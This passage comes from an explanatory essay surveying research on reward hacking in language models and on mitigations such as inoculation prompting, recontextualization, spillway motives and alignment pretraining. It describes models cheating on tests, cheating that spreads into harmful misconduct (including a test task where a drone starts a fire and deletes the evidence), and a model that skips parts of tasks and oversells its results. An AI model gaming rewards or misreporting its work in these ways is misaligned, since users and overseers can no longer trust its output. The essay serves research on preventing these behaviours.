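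A follow-up, *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025), used 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm a cheat would do and whether anyone was watching. Models trained on cheats that did little harm became more willing to cheat in ways that did serious harm. In one test task, a drone earned a point for each hot spot it photographed in a warehouse, and could earn more by starting a fire and deleting the evidence. However, some models seem to have treated such tasks as unrealistic puzzles. The result is also about more harmful cheating for a reward, so it supports only part of the story about the nurse, where no reward is at stake.

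In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models carried cheating over from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Cheating can evidently spread into other misconduct, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the training instructions. For the payroll task, the developer would add a line such as "Passing these tests is all that matters here, so special-case them if you like." The assistant would still return £132 and receive the reward, but the prompt would now allow this. The developer would remove the line after training.

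Two papers introduced the method in October 2025, both using models trained on examples. In one of them, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four bad habits.

| Habit in the training examples | Instruction added in training | Effect once the instruction was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | More correct programs and less cheating |
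| High scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Give such reviews higher scores | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreement with the user's answer to a maths problem | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Rude replies on an internet forum | Write a very mean reply | Less harassment and slightly more persuasive replies |

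In their own *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest why this works. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish answers likely, so training put little pressure on the model to change its general choice of language.

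When a model learns from an example, the push towards the example's behaviour is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that behaviour. For example, if the payroll assistant cheats 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.99, but if a prompt that invites cheating raises the rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.10. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model generally protected it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the comparison worked.

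The surprise may also come from what the cheat suggests about the assistant. A dishonest assistant might cheat even when the rules forbid it, but an obedient one might also cheat if instructed to. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training may reinforce both a model's conduct and how the model views that conduct, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than decisive.

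The method also worked with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment. The model kept cheating, but its other misconduct fell almost to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same in *Shallow Beliefs*, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Their inoculation prompt said that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case". But Golechha and colleagues got results too noisy to settle the matter, and the average rate of misconduct was highest with the prompt that asked the model to cheat.

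### What inoculation leaves behind

The main drawback is that the cheating can continue. In the care home, the assistant might now tell the nurse the truth about her wages, but its payroll program could still get them wrong. Tan and colleagues trained models with a prompt that said they were malicious and evil. This prevented most of the wider misconduct, but even without the prompt, the models kept the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code.

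A prompt that describes the cheat itself can sometimes also remove the habit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time during inoculated training, but almost never after the researchers removed the added line. Whether the habit disappears may depend on how closely the prompt describes the behaviour. Small changes in wording can matter too. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

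An inoculated model can also keep the wider misconduct and show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misconduct could be triggered by the inoculation prompt or by harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. An instruction never to special-case tests might therefore backfire. The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers or when the training examples included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, but neither removed the problem completely.

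*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reproduces an exchange in which Oliver Habryka raised a broader objection. A developer can tell a model that cheating is fine in a game, but can't say the same about work that matters. Inoculation stops a model from learning malice when it is rewarded for cheating, but does nothing about an assistant that has some other reason to take control.

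### Changing the prompt afterwards

A model that has permission to cheat may learn to do so sooner, and then training sees fewer honest attempts. Recontextualization avoids this by changing the prompt after the model has answered. Wichers and colleagues outline the procedure as future work:

1. The model receives the ordinary prompt, *x*, and writes an answer, *y*.
2. The developer replaces *x* with *x*′, a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour.
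3. Training updates the model as if it had written *y* in response to *x*′.

The payroll assistant would try the task under normal instructions, and only the prompt used for the training update, *x*′, would include permission to special-case the tests. If the assistant cheated, training would connect the cheat with the permission. The drawback is that the assistant might rarely give the same answer if it had read *x*′, so the update would use behaviour that doesn't quite match its prompt.

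*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that labels each training task with the kind of evaluation it will receive. The model is meant to learn how weak and strong evaluation differ, so that developers can later ask for behaviour suited to stronger evaluation. So far only two small experiments support the method.

### Giving cheating a harmless motive

In May 2026 Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposed teaching the model a limited motive before reinforcement learning begins. The motive is to score well on the current task by the criteria the model has been given. When training rewards a cheat, it should strengthen this motive instead of malice or a wish for power, much as a spillway lets excess water escape without breaking the dam.

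After training, the developer promises the model a full score for anything harmless, as in the earlier proposal for reward-seeking models. This removes the reason to cheat only if the cheating comes from a desire for high scores, which is the motive the spillway is meant to create. The model must also believe what the developer says about scores, and its motive must not change during use.

Redwood Research published the proposal without experimental results and listed several ways it could fail. A model might learn to end every difficult program early by reflex, and the promise of full marks wouldn't stop that. The model might also lose its other motives during training.

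In Jose and Stastny's experiment, changing how a model described cheating did not prevent misalignment from spreading to its other behavior. They trained Llama on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. Its answers then described cheating favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents.

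A second set of documents worked as intended. They said that cheating models tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't seem to make. After learning to cheat, the model gave such judgements more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. A spillway might therefore link cheating to a wish for marks without breaking the link between cheating and malice. These results come from one model and a fairly small amount of text.

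### Rewarding good traits

If bad habits can spread, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026). They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, and mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning.

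The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks (83%) than a model given the same amount of training without them. The benchmarks covered deception, cheating, health advice and other subjects. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of cheating and deception in other fields. It was also harder to push into giving bad health advice with a hostile prompt, but it still responded to helpful instructions.

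Jagadeesh and colleagues also gave models further training on bad medical advice. The model with good-trait training resisted the wider damage much better, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain part of the difference. The count of 44 benchmarks doesn't show how large the gains were, and an assistant can improve on average and still cheat when a task is impossible.

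Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that methods like these may not be enough in practice. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic probably used inoculation prompting to train that model, but the model still cheats on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones. Greenblatt found that it also skipped parts of long tasks and oversold the result. Inoculation may have prevented something worse, but users still received work they couldn't trust.

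The experiments also test the fixes on misconduct that is easy to see. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, points out that misaligned models so far have often written their bad intentions in their reasoning and misbehaved in tests designed to tempt them. If more capable models hide their aims better, developers might struggle to tell whether an inoculation prompt had worked.

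### Can failure stories make themselves come true?

A model's pretraining data includes internet accounts of AI systems that cheat, deceive and seize power. If the model learns from these accounts how AI assistants usually behave, it might behave that way too.

In 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated one set of documents describing Claude as often gaming its reward and another describing it as never doing so. Neither set demonstrated the behaviour. The researchers then trained each pretrained model on one of the sets and measured how often it gamed a range of office tasks.

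| Model | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, one of the most capable tested | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The first set of documents also made Haiku try to overwrite a test more often, but only in 0.09% of attempts, up from 0.02%. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most serious effects and weakened the others. However, when the researchers later rewarded some of the models for cheating, those trained on the first set reasoned about reward much more often, so the documents still had an influence that ordinary tests could miss.

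In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was made-up documents about AI systems facing important choices. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option in two-way questions about such situations.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
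|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. After the same post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary-text model after post-training, possibly because a model has to represent bad behaviour clearly before later training can suppress it.

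OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* then tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained copies of the model on 230,000 documents of one kind or the other, then trained them in reasoning. The copies differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions. In more realistic conversations, both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set, and on agent tasks there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI added the documents later than Tice and colleagues did and used no safety training, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

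*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that other results are mixed too. In a more favourable one, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's intended values could change what it learned from later training, so that two models with identical later training could end up with different values.

### Should people publish failure stories?

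These studies are a weak argument for keeping failure stories private. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of bad examples in pretraining alone, and the rate of bad choices on the matching questions rose by only six points. A 10,000-word story contains roughly 13,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take more than 350,000 such stories. Publishing a story also lets other researchers find its mistakes and fix the training method it describes.

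Developers have more control over the effect than writers do. They can leave failure stories out of the training text, but Tice and colleagues' filter flagged more than 9% of their pretraining data and would have removed much harmless discussion of AI. Adding many examples of assistants that resist the same temptations seems more promising, at least for behaviour close to those examples.

Practical instructions for cheating deserve more caution. Jose and Stastny's documents described and praised specific cheats, and nearly every model given them was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps. A story about an assistant that games a payroll test can explain the incentive without including a working exploit for a test that developers still use.
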